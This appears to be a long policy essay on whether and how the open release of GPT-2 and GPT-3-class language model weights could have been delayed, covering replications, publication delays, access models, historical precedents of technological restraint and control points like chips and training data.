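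OpenAI's partners studied the larger versions under a legal agreement, while its own staff watched online forums for signs of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of press coverage. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved understood little about machine learning. OpenAI could not see what hostile states or organised criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

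Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small difference between the last two as one reason for publishing the full model in November.

Work on detecting machine-written text went less well. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose such a detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and a newspaper runs it on 100,000 submitted articles, 1,000 of them machine-written. It would flag 950 machine-written articles and 4,950 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* estimated that a usable detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. One of the main defences that the delay was meant to allow time for was therefore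 not ready when the delay ended.

It's also unclear how much harm the delay prevented. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November, although smaller versions had been public for months. Looking back on the decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team at the time, said that well-founded predictions about AI risks do eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). This is a problem for anyone who withholds a model, because six months of delay achieves little if the harm is still years away.

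### Leahy's replica

In June 2019 Connor Leahy announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, and EleutherAI did not yet exist. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project, according to his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Google lent him the chips for free. He told Shevlane that the computing would otherwise have cost around $43,000, and he believed his final machine was more powerful than the one OpenAI had used.

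Leahy's copy performed much worse than GPT-2. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better. On WikiText2, a test that uses Wikipedia articles, Leahy's model scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. On LAMBADA, another test, they scored 109.47 and 8.63. Leahy concluded that his model was probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

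Leahy had collected similar text, had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had read its paper, yet his model fell far short of OpenAI's. OpenAI had not published its training code or all of its settings, so he had to guess how it had fed documents to the model. He also used a different training algorithm, because the usual one needed more memory than his chips had. Errors in his testing code hid the shortfall until OpenAI helped him. Data and computing power were not enough on the first attempt, although Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix. Rowan Zellers, the lead author of Grover, agreed that another month and more text would have given a much better result.

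Before anyone knew how weak the model was, Leahy spent an hour on a call with Clark and two of GPT-2's authors. They told him more about possible misuse, but he still intended to publish. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build very powerful AI safely. Shlegeris told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that OpenAI's attempt to establish a habit of caution mattered because the field would need that habit when it built something truly dangerous.

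Leahy explained his decision in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He argued that researchers should be able to postpone a release without ridicule, even if their worries later prove mistaken, because otherwise competition will weaken safety precautions. He told Shevlane that he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break such a norm.

Leahy's restraint had no direct effect on access, since OpenAI had already published something at least as good. He had also put his code online, along with a model smaller than the one he withheld but slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released. When a reader called the gesture symbolic, he agreed. Even a perfect copy would have reached the public only about seven weeks before OpenGPT-2 did. One person's restraint delays access only until the next capable person publishes, unless it persuades that person to hold back too.

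### OpenGPT-2

It did not persuade Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models. They published OpenGPT-2 on 22 August 2019. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training the model at about $50,000 of cloud computing. They adapted the code that Grover's developers published in May and kept most of its settings, so they had to guess much less than Leahy did. On most tests their model's perplexity was close to GPT-2's. Shevlane judges it slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

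The $50,000 covers only one training run. The students trained ten versions, using about $500,000 of free computing from Google, and the first version was the best. Gokaslan thought someone willing to wait more than a month could train such a model for under $10,000.

The students gave two reasons for publishing. So many people could copy GPT-2 that withholding it would not stop an attacker, and language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by other language models. The first reason has some merit, but a typical spammer can't spend $50,000 or get Google to pay it.

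OpenAI had no chance to argue with the students as it had with Leahy, who announced his plan weeks ahead. The students had emailed technical questions to some of GPT-2's authors and got no reply, and they did not contact the policy team. Gokaslan recalled that the Google staff who provided the computing asked the students to publish quietly, to avoid the kind of attention Leahy had attracted. Google wanted researchers to produce large models on its chips because this showed customers what the chips could do.

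### Why one company's restraint went further

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full-sized GPT-2 delayed public access to such a model by six months, partly because only OpenAI had a good copy in February and partly because other companies followed its example. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published the full-sized model.

Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and NVIDIA held back for reasons that had little to do with the danger of the model itself. Hugging Face, which later started the BLOOM project, thought it would be unfair to OpenAI to publish first after borrowing so much from GPT-2. AI21 Labs thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news but held back out of respect for colleagues who disagreed. NVIDIA published only the code for its 8.3-billion-parameter model. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid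 bad publicity, which may have mattered as much as its commercial reasons for keeping the weights.

OpenAI's public warnings had made release embarrassing for all of these companies, so their decisions were not independent. The same pressure had little effect on students. It may even have encouraged them, as Leahy said that putting something off limits made it more enticing.

Once one equivalent was public, the others had less reason to wait. Grover's developers published their largest version in September and said this would do little harm because similar models were already available. Salesforce argued in its paper on CTRL that scientists' self-restraint was not adequate to govern misuse. An OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of such models had contributed to the company's own final release. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in November that "security through obscurity" was no longer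 a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results. MIT Technology Review had already reported in August that some researchers thought the replicas made OpenAI's caution pointless. It also quoted Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which worked with OpenAI on publication norms, calling the staged release "a useful experiment".

### Holding back the papers

The developers of GPT-3 and Gopher withheld the weights and also delayed the papers. Cottier assumes that evaluating such a model and writing the paper takes about three months, and counts any time beyond that as delay.

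| Model | Training finished | Paper published | Estimated avoidable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About October 2019 | May 2020 | 4 months |
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | 9 months |

The figure for GPT-3 is less reliable than the one for Gopher, because Cottier had to guess when GPT-3's training ended, whereas DeepMind gave a date for Gopher. Some of the GPT-3 delay was certainly deliberate. An OpenAI employee said in an interview that the company had postponed the paper partly out of concern about much more powerful AI, then added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The employee also described the strain of waiting while a competitor might publish first.

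OpenAI also tried to make the GPT-3 paper dull, and it did not publish the blog post with which it normally announced major results. For about six weeks, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2% of their later peak. OpenAI ended this quiet period itself by giving outsiders access to the model through its API. Searches rose sharply in mid-July, when early users posted demonstrations of GPT-3 writing working software.

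Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind kept the model's code, data and weights private to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm without further work on alignment. Cottier suspects the same motive for the late paper and thinks both delays significantly slowed other developers. This is plausible for GPT-3, which several groups set out to copy, but less convincing for Gopher. Meta finished training OPT-175B in about January 2022 after a 78-day project, so it must have started around October 2021, before the Gopher paper came out. An earlier paper might have prompted Meta to start sooner, but there is no direct evidence of this.

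Google described its conversational model LaMDA in January 2022 but did not release the weights, mainly for ethical reasons, according to former Google engineer Iulia Turc. That choice cannot have delayed access to a model of this kind by much, because Meta offered researchers OPT-175B four months later and Yandex let anyone download YaLM-100B a month after that. Google had been less cautious in October 2019, when it published the 11-billion-parameter T5 while OpenAI was still withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. T5 was better suited to tasks such as translation and summarising than to writing freely.

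EleutherAI may have held back too. It stopped at 20 billion parameters mainly because it could not get more chips, but a former participant says some members also wanted to avoid racing the leading laboratories. Nobody can tell how much that second reason mattered, but it could have delayed a public GPT-3 by roughly four to five months at most. If EleutherAI had built a full GPT-3 by February 2022 instead of its smaller model, the public would have had one that much sooner than YaLM-100B. Cottier doubted that the group could have done so even with enough chips.

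### What would have happened without GPT-3

Whether OpenAI could have delayed the whole field by keeping quiet depends on when someone else would have built a similar model. Cottier first asked when experts in early 2020 should have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute, and combined three answers.

| Method | How long after May 2020 such a model was due | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
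| Upper edge of that growth, since record-setting models run ahead of the average | 2 months | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher at an AI safety laboratory | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The result depends heavily on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement. A reader who trusts only the upper edge of the trend would conclude that GPT-3 arrived almost on time, and one who trusts only the average would say it came two years early. The first row is itself an average of five different trend lines, whose predictions run from 9 to 75 months. Cottier says that the interval should probably be wider, because the first two methods use the same data.

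He then estimated that GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by 6 months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from the 11 months and reduced the figure, partly because Turc had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but no surprise. Irving, on the other hand, said that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an extra push, but did not make clear whether he meant the published paper, the publicity in July or what people at DeepMind had heard privately.

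Cottier's third estimate is that another developer would have taken 6 months, again with an interval of 1 to 18, to discover a model with similar abilities if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on scaling laws. He says he took this number from his second estimate. The three figures are therefore one piece of evidence rather than three, since they come from a single line of reasoning that rests on a noisy trend and the recollections of three people.

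Events give them some independent support. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, so every large laboratory could read that bigger models would be predictably better. No other developer announced a model on GPT-3's scale until Naver in May 2021, a year after the GPT-3 paper. If someone had been close behind OpenAI, a rival model would probably have appeared sooner. DeepMind did finish Gopher privately within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but by then it had seen GPT-3.

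### Announcements and weights

These estimates suggest that announcing a result can speed up leading laboratories more than publishing weights does. Google and DeepMind had the people and chips to build their own model of this size once they knew it was worth building. They learned little from the weights released in 2022 because their own work was already more advanced. Cottier estimated that OPT-175B and BLOOM sped up progress by about half a month, with an interval of zero to two months, and only on practical tasks. He expected no significant effect on the basic abilities of new models.

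GPT-2 fits this pattern. More than five groups rebuilt it within six months using little more than a paper, a small version of the model and the knowledge that it worked. Clark later made the same point about VALL-E 2, a voice-cloning system that Microsoft described but did not release. He wrote in his newsletter that showing something can be done sometimes does more to start its spread than distributing the original research. EleutherAI's 2021 essay relies on a stronger version of this idea.

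However, keeping weights private does delay groups such as universities and spammers. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights with the paper, anyone could have downloaded them 25 months before YaLM-100B appeared. Keeping the paper secret as well would have added perhaps another 6 months to the delay. So withholding the weights accounted for most of the delay for these groups, but made almost no difference to DeepMind.

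The delay from withholding weights was also longer for the model that cost more to copy. A rough copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train and appeared after 6 months. Meta's copy of GPT-3 cost about $1.7 million for the final run and took 23 months. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and free chips from Google distorted the first, but developers should expect a shorter delay when a model is cheaper to copy.

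### Who has to wait

Whether delay is useful depends on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a laboratory that keeps a potentially dangerous model private. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and defenders, such as the many people who maintain and protect software, both look for a substitute, which they might build, steal, copy from a hosted model or download from a foreign developer.

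Each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute. If its rate is λ per year, it waits 1/λ years on average. The model measures a group's total access as its expected years with a substitute, counting later years for less. With a discount rate ρ, this comes to

A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

which rises with λ. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster, a result that the paper calls access inversion. In the paper's baseline case, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and defenders 0.70, so they wait 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. The imbalance exists but is small.

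After t years of restriction, a group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λt). If the model is worth one unit of capability to everyone, releasing it at the start would therefore raise the group's expected capability at year t by e^(−λt) units.

| Time after the decision | Sophisticated adversaries (λ = 0.95) | Defenders (λ = 0.70) | Opportunistic misusers (λ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
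| 6 months | 0.62 | 0.70 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | Nearly 1 |

The last column gives the strongest argument for withholding. Opportunistic misusers are people who would misuse a model they could download but would never bother to obtain a substitute. While a restriction lasts, it keeps almost all of the capability from them.

The rates are assumptions, and other values reverse the result. If adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year. The constant rates also fit GPT-3's history badly. At a rate of 0.70, half of the defenders would have had a substitute within a year, but hardly anyone outside a few large companies had comparable weights by May 2021, though approved customers could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. Large companies got their own models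 long before universities, which at least supports the assumption that well-funded groups find substitutes sooner.

Commey does not conclude that release is better. The full model also counts the benefits of wide access and the harm from opportunistic misuse and from being unable to recall published weights. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it 1.72 years later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, permanent restriction third and release with minimal restrictions last. When the paper varies 13 assumptions together, permanent restriction is best in 8% to 32% of cases, depending on how widely they vary.

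OpenAI's work with its four partners on GPT-2 resembled the policy of giving defenders a head start. Such a head start achieves something only if the defenders have working protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of that is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the paper's baseline μ of 2.5, which means about five months of work on average, six months gives a 60% chance of success. Any real figure for GPT-2 would have been lower, since OpenAI still had no reliable detector after almost nine months.

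The choice between restriction and release depends a good deal on how much harm opportunistic misusers would do. Permanent restriction is the best policy in 2.5% of the paper's cases where that harm is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% of those where it is in the highest quarter. OpenAI spent nine months looking for such misusers of GPT-2 and found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written the code for it.

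## Whether a technology that can be built must be built

Many people who call the release of GPT-3-class models inevitable are applying a general belief that once the ingredients of an invention exist, somebody will make it, and anyone who refuses only delays it. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that human choices have little influence on where it ends up.

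### Simultaneous invention

The oldest evidence for this belief is that people working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 examples. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

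Simultaneous inventions are the nearest thing to running history twice. If Bell had never lived, the world would still have had Gray's telephone. But a list of such inventions leaves out technologies that went unbuilt for decades after they became possible, and those that nobody ever tried to build.

The sociologist Robert Merton, who developed the idea further, added a second condition. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. If the number of investigators falls far enough, Merton warned, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". Historians know who succeeded, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed.

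Suppose each group working on a problem has a 20% chance of solving it in any year. With ten groups, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 89%. With two groups, it is 36%, and reaching 89% takes five years. With fewer groups, the discovery is about as certain in the end but comes much later.

Before May 2020, large language models met Merton's first condition (the tools exist) better than his second (many researchers are working on the problem). Google and DeepMind had the tools but had not yet used them to train a model of GPT-3's size. The GPT-3 paper then drew many more groups to the problem, so simultaneous invention is a good reason to expect several of them to succeed in training a model of that size.

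The desire for credit is a much weaker reason to expect developers to publish a model's weights than to build the model, since they can get the credit from a paper alone, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of the belief that any technology that can be built will be built. He calls it the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Neglecting one line of research does not rule out the capability it could have produced, he argues, because researchers may reach it by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

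Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology that physics allows might stay too difficult to build however long people worked on it, or people might never develop one they could have built. He also leaves open whether development efforts will continue.

The conjecture has no deadline, and the delay can be long. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg gives the example of a mechanical programmable calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, well over a century after Babbage's contemporaries could probably have made the parts accurately enough.

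Bostrom's conjecture also does not imply that anyone will share a capability. He says that people may obtain one and never use it. Humanity obtained GPT-3's capabilities when OpenAI trained the model, and the conjecture would be just as true if the weights never left OpenAI's machines.

The argument that open release is inevitable needs a further premise, which Sandberg supplies. He observes that technological abilities generally become easier to acquire and more widespread over time, and that any large group of people contains some outliers. As training gets cheaper, the group of capable developers grows until it includes someone who wants to publish. This is probably the best general argument that GPT-3-class weights would have become public at some point. At 2026 prices, many rich individuals could pay for a model the size of LLaMA-13B alone. The argument is much weaker for 2022, when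 training cost several times more and chips were hard to get.

### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate whole jobs, make a more sweeping version of the argument. Fortune reported that all three came from the research group Epoch AI, and two led the correction of DeepMind's scaling law. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

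Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, start from the premise that people discover the order of technologies rather than choose it, because each invention depends on earlier ones. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. They add that isolated societies arrive at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army.

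Their next premise is that attempts to prevent a technology's development fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They believe AI offers such advantages and conclude that machines will take over virtually all jobs. In their view, people can hasten or delay this outcome but can't avoid it.

Barnett and colleagues narrow the claim to account for obvious counterexamples. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. They also say human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and has been feasible for only about a generation. They regard nuclear weapons as a fairer test, since nothing else is as powerful and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

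These exceptions make the thesis hard to refute. If people give up a technology, a defender can usually say that it had a substitute or that its benefits came too slowly. Still, the narrower claim is plausible, and it gives a usable test for GPT-3. Training such a model may give a company an advantage, but publishing the weights gives it no overwhelming advantage, because every competitor gets the same file. For most customers, OpenAI's API was also a substitute for the weights. By the essay's test, the open release of GPT-3-class models therefore resembles nuclear power more than nuclear weapons, and people could have restricted it.

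### Valuable technologies that people left alone

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts disputes the premise about incentives. She lists about ten fields in which she thinks worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed valuable work, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

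Valuable work can also go undone for years when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought" and that people make real choices about technology.

She suspects that people who discuss AI tend to treat even slight pressure to build a technology as irresistible, and any temporary pause as worthless. Coordination also does not require a world treaty. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, for example, largely without negotiating over it.

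Grace also questions whether developers are really in a race. In one of her simple games, two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI system. Building costs one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both of them ten units. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. These are the average results for one player:

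| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if both expect it. But with the same gains and losses, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and never build if it is above 90%. Nobody seriously thought that a GPT-3-class model could cause such a catastrophe, so the game gives developers no reason to hold back. The argument for restraint is stronger for much more dangerous systems.

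Grace's list is a set of quick judgements, and some entries may have failed for ordinary technical or commercial reasons. Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases more closely: nuclear power, deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, and geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere). AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the three cases.

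Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the proposal to 1974 and says an informal scientific taboo on studying it lasted until 2006, when one prestigious scientist, the editor of a major climate journal, broke it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

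The main weakness of these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that nobody knows who could have profited from the technologies. A cooler planet would benefit almost everyone, but no company could charge for it. Geoengineering is therefore a poor test of the Mechanize thesis, which concerns technologies that reward whoever adopts them. It is a better comparison for open weights, whose benefits also go mostly to people other than the developer who paid for the training.

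### Three cases of restraint

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest precedent for researchers pausing their own work. In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford University, asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the second would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it.

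The short pause largely ended in February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules, with the riskiest experiments still off limits. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. The biologists had wanted time to write rules and never intended to give up the technology.

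Restraint over editing human embryos has lasted longer. A change made in an embryo passes to that person's descendants, and dozens of countries forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The gene-editing tool CRISPR has made such changes much easier since 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment did not lead many others to try the same, and four years later Grace wrote that countries had still barely pursued the technology.

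Funding restrictions have been less effective. Sandberg describes how, in 1996, the United States Congress barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Private funders carried on, and some American states paid for stem-cell research to keep it from moving abroad.

Governments had a stronger incentive to build nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although many more could build them. Sweden abandoned its weapons programme in the 1960s, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. Neither has started again. Sandberg notes that governments could not keep the basic science secret, but could restrict the materials, the processes and the key components. He thinks political pressure has done more than the law to keep these controls in place.

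Barnett and colleagues count nuclear weapons as a failure of restraint, while Grace calls non-proliferation an impressive success. They are judging different claims, because the bomb was built, but most states that could have built one did not. Open release needs only one willing developer, which favours Barnett and colleagues' reading. But the comparison is imperfect, because a country that builds a bomb does not give one to everyone else.

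### How a GPT-3 project compares

Sandberg concludes from a larger set of bans that restraint tends to hold when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. It tends to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are large, and when many parties are involved. The table applies similar tests to the three cases and to a GPT-3-class model in 2020.

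| Feature | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Editing human embryos | Nuclear weapons | GPT-3-class model, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Dozens of laboratories | Many laboratories and clinics | Dozens of states | A few companies |
| Visibility of the work | Low, until scientists published | Low, until a birth | High | Low |
| Private profit | Little at the time | Some | Little, but great military value | Large from selling access, small from publishing weights |
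| Scarce inputs | Few | Specialised skill | Enriched uranium or plutonium | About a thousand advanced chips, and skilled engineers |
| Copying after one success | Others must repeat the work | Others must repeat the work | Others must build their own | Free once the weights are public |
| Stigma | Strong but brief | Strong | Strong | Weak |

Three conditions favoured restraint in 2020: few developers could build a GPT-3-class model, chips were scarce, and publishing weights brought little profit. By these measures, a GPT-3 project was easier to restrain than recombinant DNA research, which any well-equipped biology laboratory could attempt.

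The people involved were also fairly easy to influence. Sandberg argues that bans affect research and commerce more than they affect technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work in the open, for organisations that obey the law and want funding and prestige. That describes Meta, BigScience and Tsinghua University well. Large institutions like these released the first GPT-3 equivalents under their own names, and most would probably have obeyed a law against it.

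Restraint was harder because AI training can be hard to detect. A nuclear power plant is easy to recognise, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before outsiders heard of it. There was also little stigma to encourage restraint, and by 2021 EleutherAI was presenting release as a public service.

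Language models differ from the historical cases most in how easily they can be copied, but this matters only after publication. Until the weights of a GPT-3-class model are published, a developer needs scarce chips and a skilled team to produce one, somewhat as a state needs uranium to build nuclear weapons. Afterwards the weights are an ordinary file, and the relevant precedents are encryption software and file sharing, which Sandberg lists among the less successful attempts at control. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the think tank RAND, makes a similar distinction. Vermeer suggests that rules like those for nuclear technology may suit dangerous AI that takes substantial resources and has physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering and is wary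 of copying the rules for encryption.

### One failure, and no prohibition

Determinists have a good reply to the historical cases. He Jiankui broke the norm against editing embryos, but the norm survived because his success did not enable others to repeat it. A norm against publishing weights would not survive in the same way, because a single breach, such as the LLaMA leak, gives everyone the model. A ban on open weights would therefore have to be watertight, and Sandberg found that none of the bans he reviewed met that standard.

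Free copying makes lasting restraint very unlikely, but an imperfect ban can still delay the first release by years. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 20 developers are able to publish a GPT-3-class model, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so in any year. The average wait for the first release is then about six months. If a ban cuts each developer's chance to 1%, the average wait grows to five years. The delay shrinks as cheaper training makes more developers capable. With 100 developers at 1% each, the average wait is one year.

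Opponents of determinism can fairly reply that nobody had forbidden the four large releases of 2022, and that the French state had even helped with BLOOM. These releases show that some developers will publish when they are free to, but not how many would have published if they had faced prison sentences like He's or had no government funding.

Nobody stopped the open release of GPT-3-class models between 2020 and 2023, but showing that nobody could have stopped it requires evidence from people who tried. People's confidence at the time that the release was inevitable can't replace that evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that were delayed or never built, although many people at the time had thought them inevitable.

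The best evidence that a government would have failed to prevent open release comes from encryption. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, restricted its export and promoted a chip with built-in government access. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years, as the software spread over the internet. But the algorithms were already public, and one programmer with a home computer could turn them into a working program, whereas nobody could train GPT-3 that way. The controls also had some effect while they lasted, because American companies had to sell weaker versions of their products abroad.

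The encryption case is strong evidence that no government could have recalled GPT-3-class weights after their release, but weak evidence about a rule applied earlier, when only a few organisations had enough chips to train such a model. If several countries had adopted such a rule, it could plausibly have delayed open release by some years. But governments would have had to justify it, and there was no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused.

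## Who could stop the spread, and by what means

To delay the open release of GPT-3-class models, a rule would have had to restrict something that somebody controlled. The possible targets, in order from development to download, are chips, text, published methods, the training run, the decision to release, the websites that host the file and the computers of the people who download it. Control is easiest at the start because only a few companies sell advanced chips by the thousand, whereas anyone can copy a file. But early restrictions also do the most harm to uninvolved people, since most people who buy chips or download web text have no plans to publish a large model.

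### Chips and cloud computing

In 2020 most developers outside Google and Huawei used chips that NVIDIA designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured, and many rented them from a handful of cloud firms. A project on GPT-3's scale needed roughly 400 to 1,000 connected chips for two to four months, and a cloud firm knows which customers order that many. It could have asked what a customer planned to do with the weights, and refused the order. EleutherAI stopped at a ninth of GPT-3's size because it lacked enough chips, which suggests that a refusal could have kept a developer from training a model as large as GPT-3.

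A seller of computing power that refuses a developer loses money, and the developer can go to a competitor. Only a government could have made all the sellers refuse at once. Cloud firms also had no leverage over a developer with its own machines, such as Yandex. They had some leverage over Meta, which trained OPT-175B on chips rented from Microsoft's cloud, as Microsoft announced in May 2022.

The United States restricted advanced chips for China, but for another purpose and too late to affect GPT-3 equivalents. The rule took effect on 7 October 2022, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). By then Tsinghua University had trained GLM-130B on NVIDIA's A100s, and anyone could download YaLM-100B and BLOOM. The rule was meant to hold back China's military and supercomputing, so it did not restrict Meta or the institute in Abu Dhabi that rented chips from Amazon. Licensing for China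 has since become stricter, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the city of Shenzhen.

Export rules do not remove chips a country already has. The United States cut off exports of advanced chips to Russia in February 2022, but Yandex still published YaLM-100B that June.

Chip controls may even encourage open release. A chip shortage slows Chinese companies' training, but according to Webster it also gives them more reason to let other companies run their finished models.

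Restricting access to chips has long ceased to be a useful way to control the spread of GPT-3-class models. A training run the size of LLaMA-13B's would take 64 NVIDIA H100s about five weeks at 40% utilisation. Cloud firms routinely receive orders of that size, and refusing them all would shut out many laboratories and startups.

### Text and published methods

Nobody could have withheld the training text. Common Crawl could have closed its archive, and websites could have blocked its crawler, but thousands of people already had copies of the older pages. Closing the archive would also have hurt the researchers who use it for other purposes.

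Developers can still choose what to leave out of the training text. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend removing hazardous material, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, which supplied the servers for GLM-130B under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The framework cites experiments in which models trained on filtered text resisted later training for harmful purposes much better than models that developers had patched afterwards. The filtering did not make the models worse at unrelated tasks.

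Filtering has gaps, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. A user can give the model the missing information through a search tool, and researchers do not yet know which texts produce which abilities. Filtering would also have done little about the misuse that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 and GPT-3, because spam, fake news and harassment need only fluent writing, which a model learns from almost all of its training text.

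In 2020, methods were easier to control than training text because OpenAI had the results and NVIDIA had the code. Cottier estimates that rival laboratories might have been delayed by about six months if OpenAI had not published its results. Withholding them would also have meant less outside scrutiny and less credit for the researchers. A method cannot be made secret again once it is published, and by 2026 the method for building a model like GPT-3 was teaching material.

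### Limits on the training run

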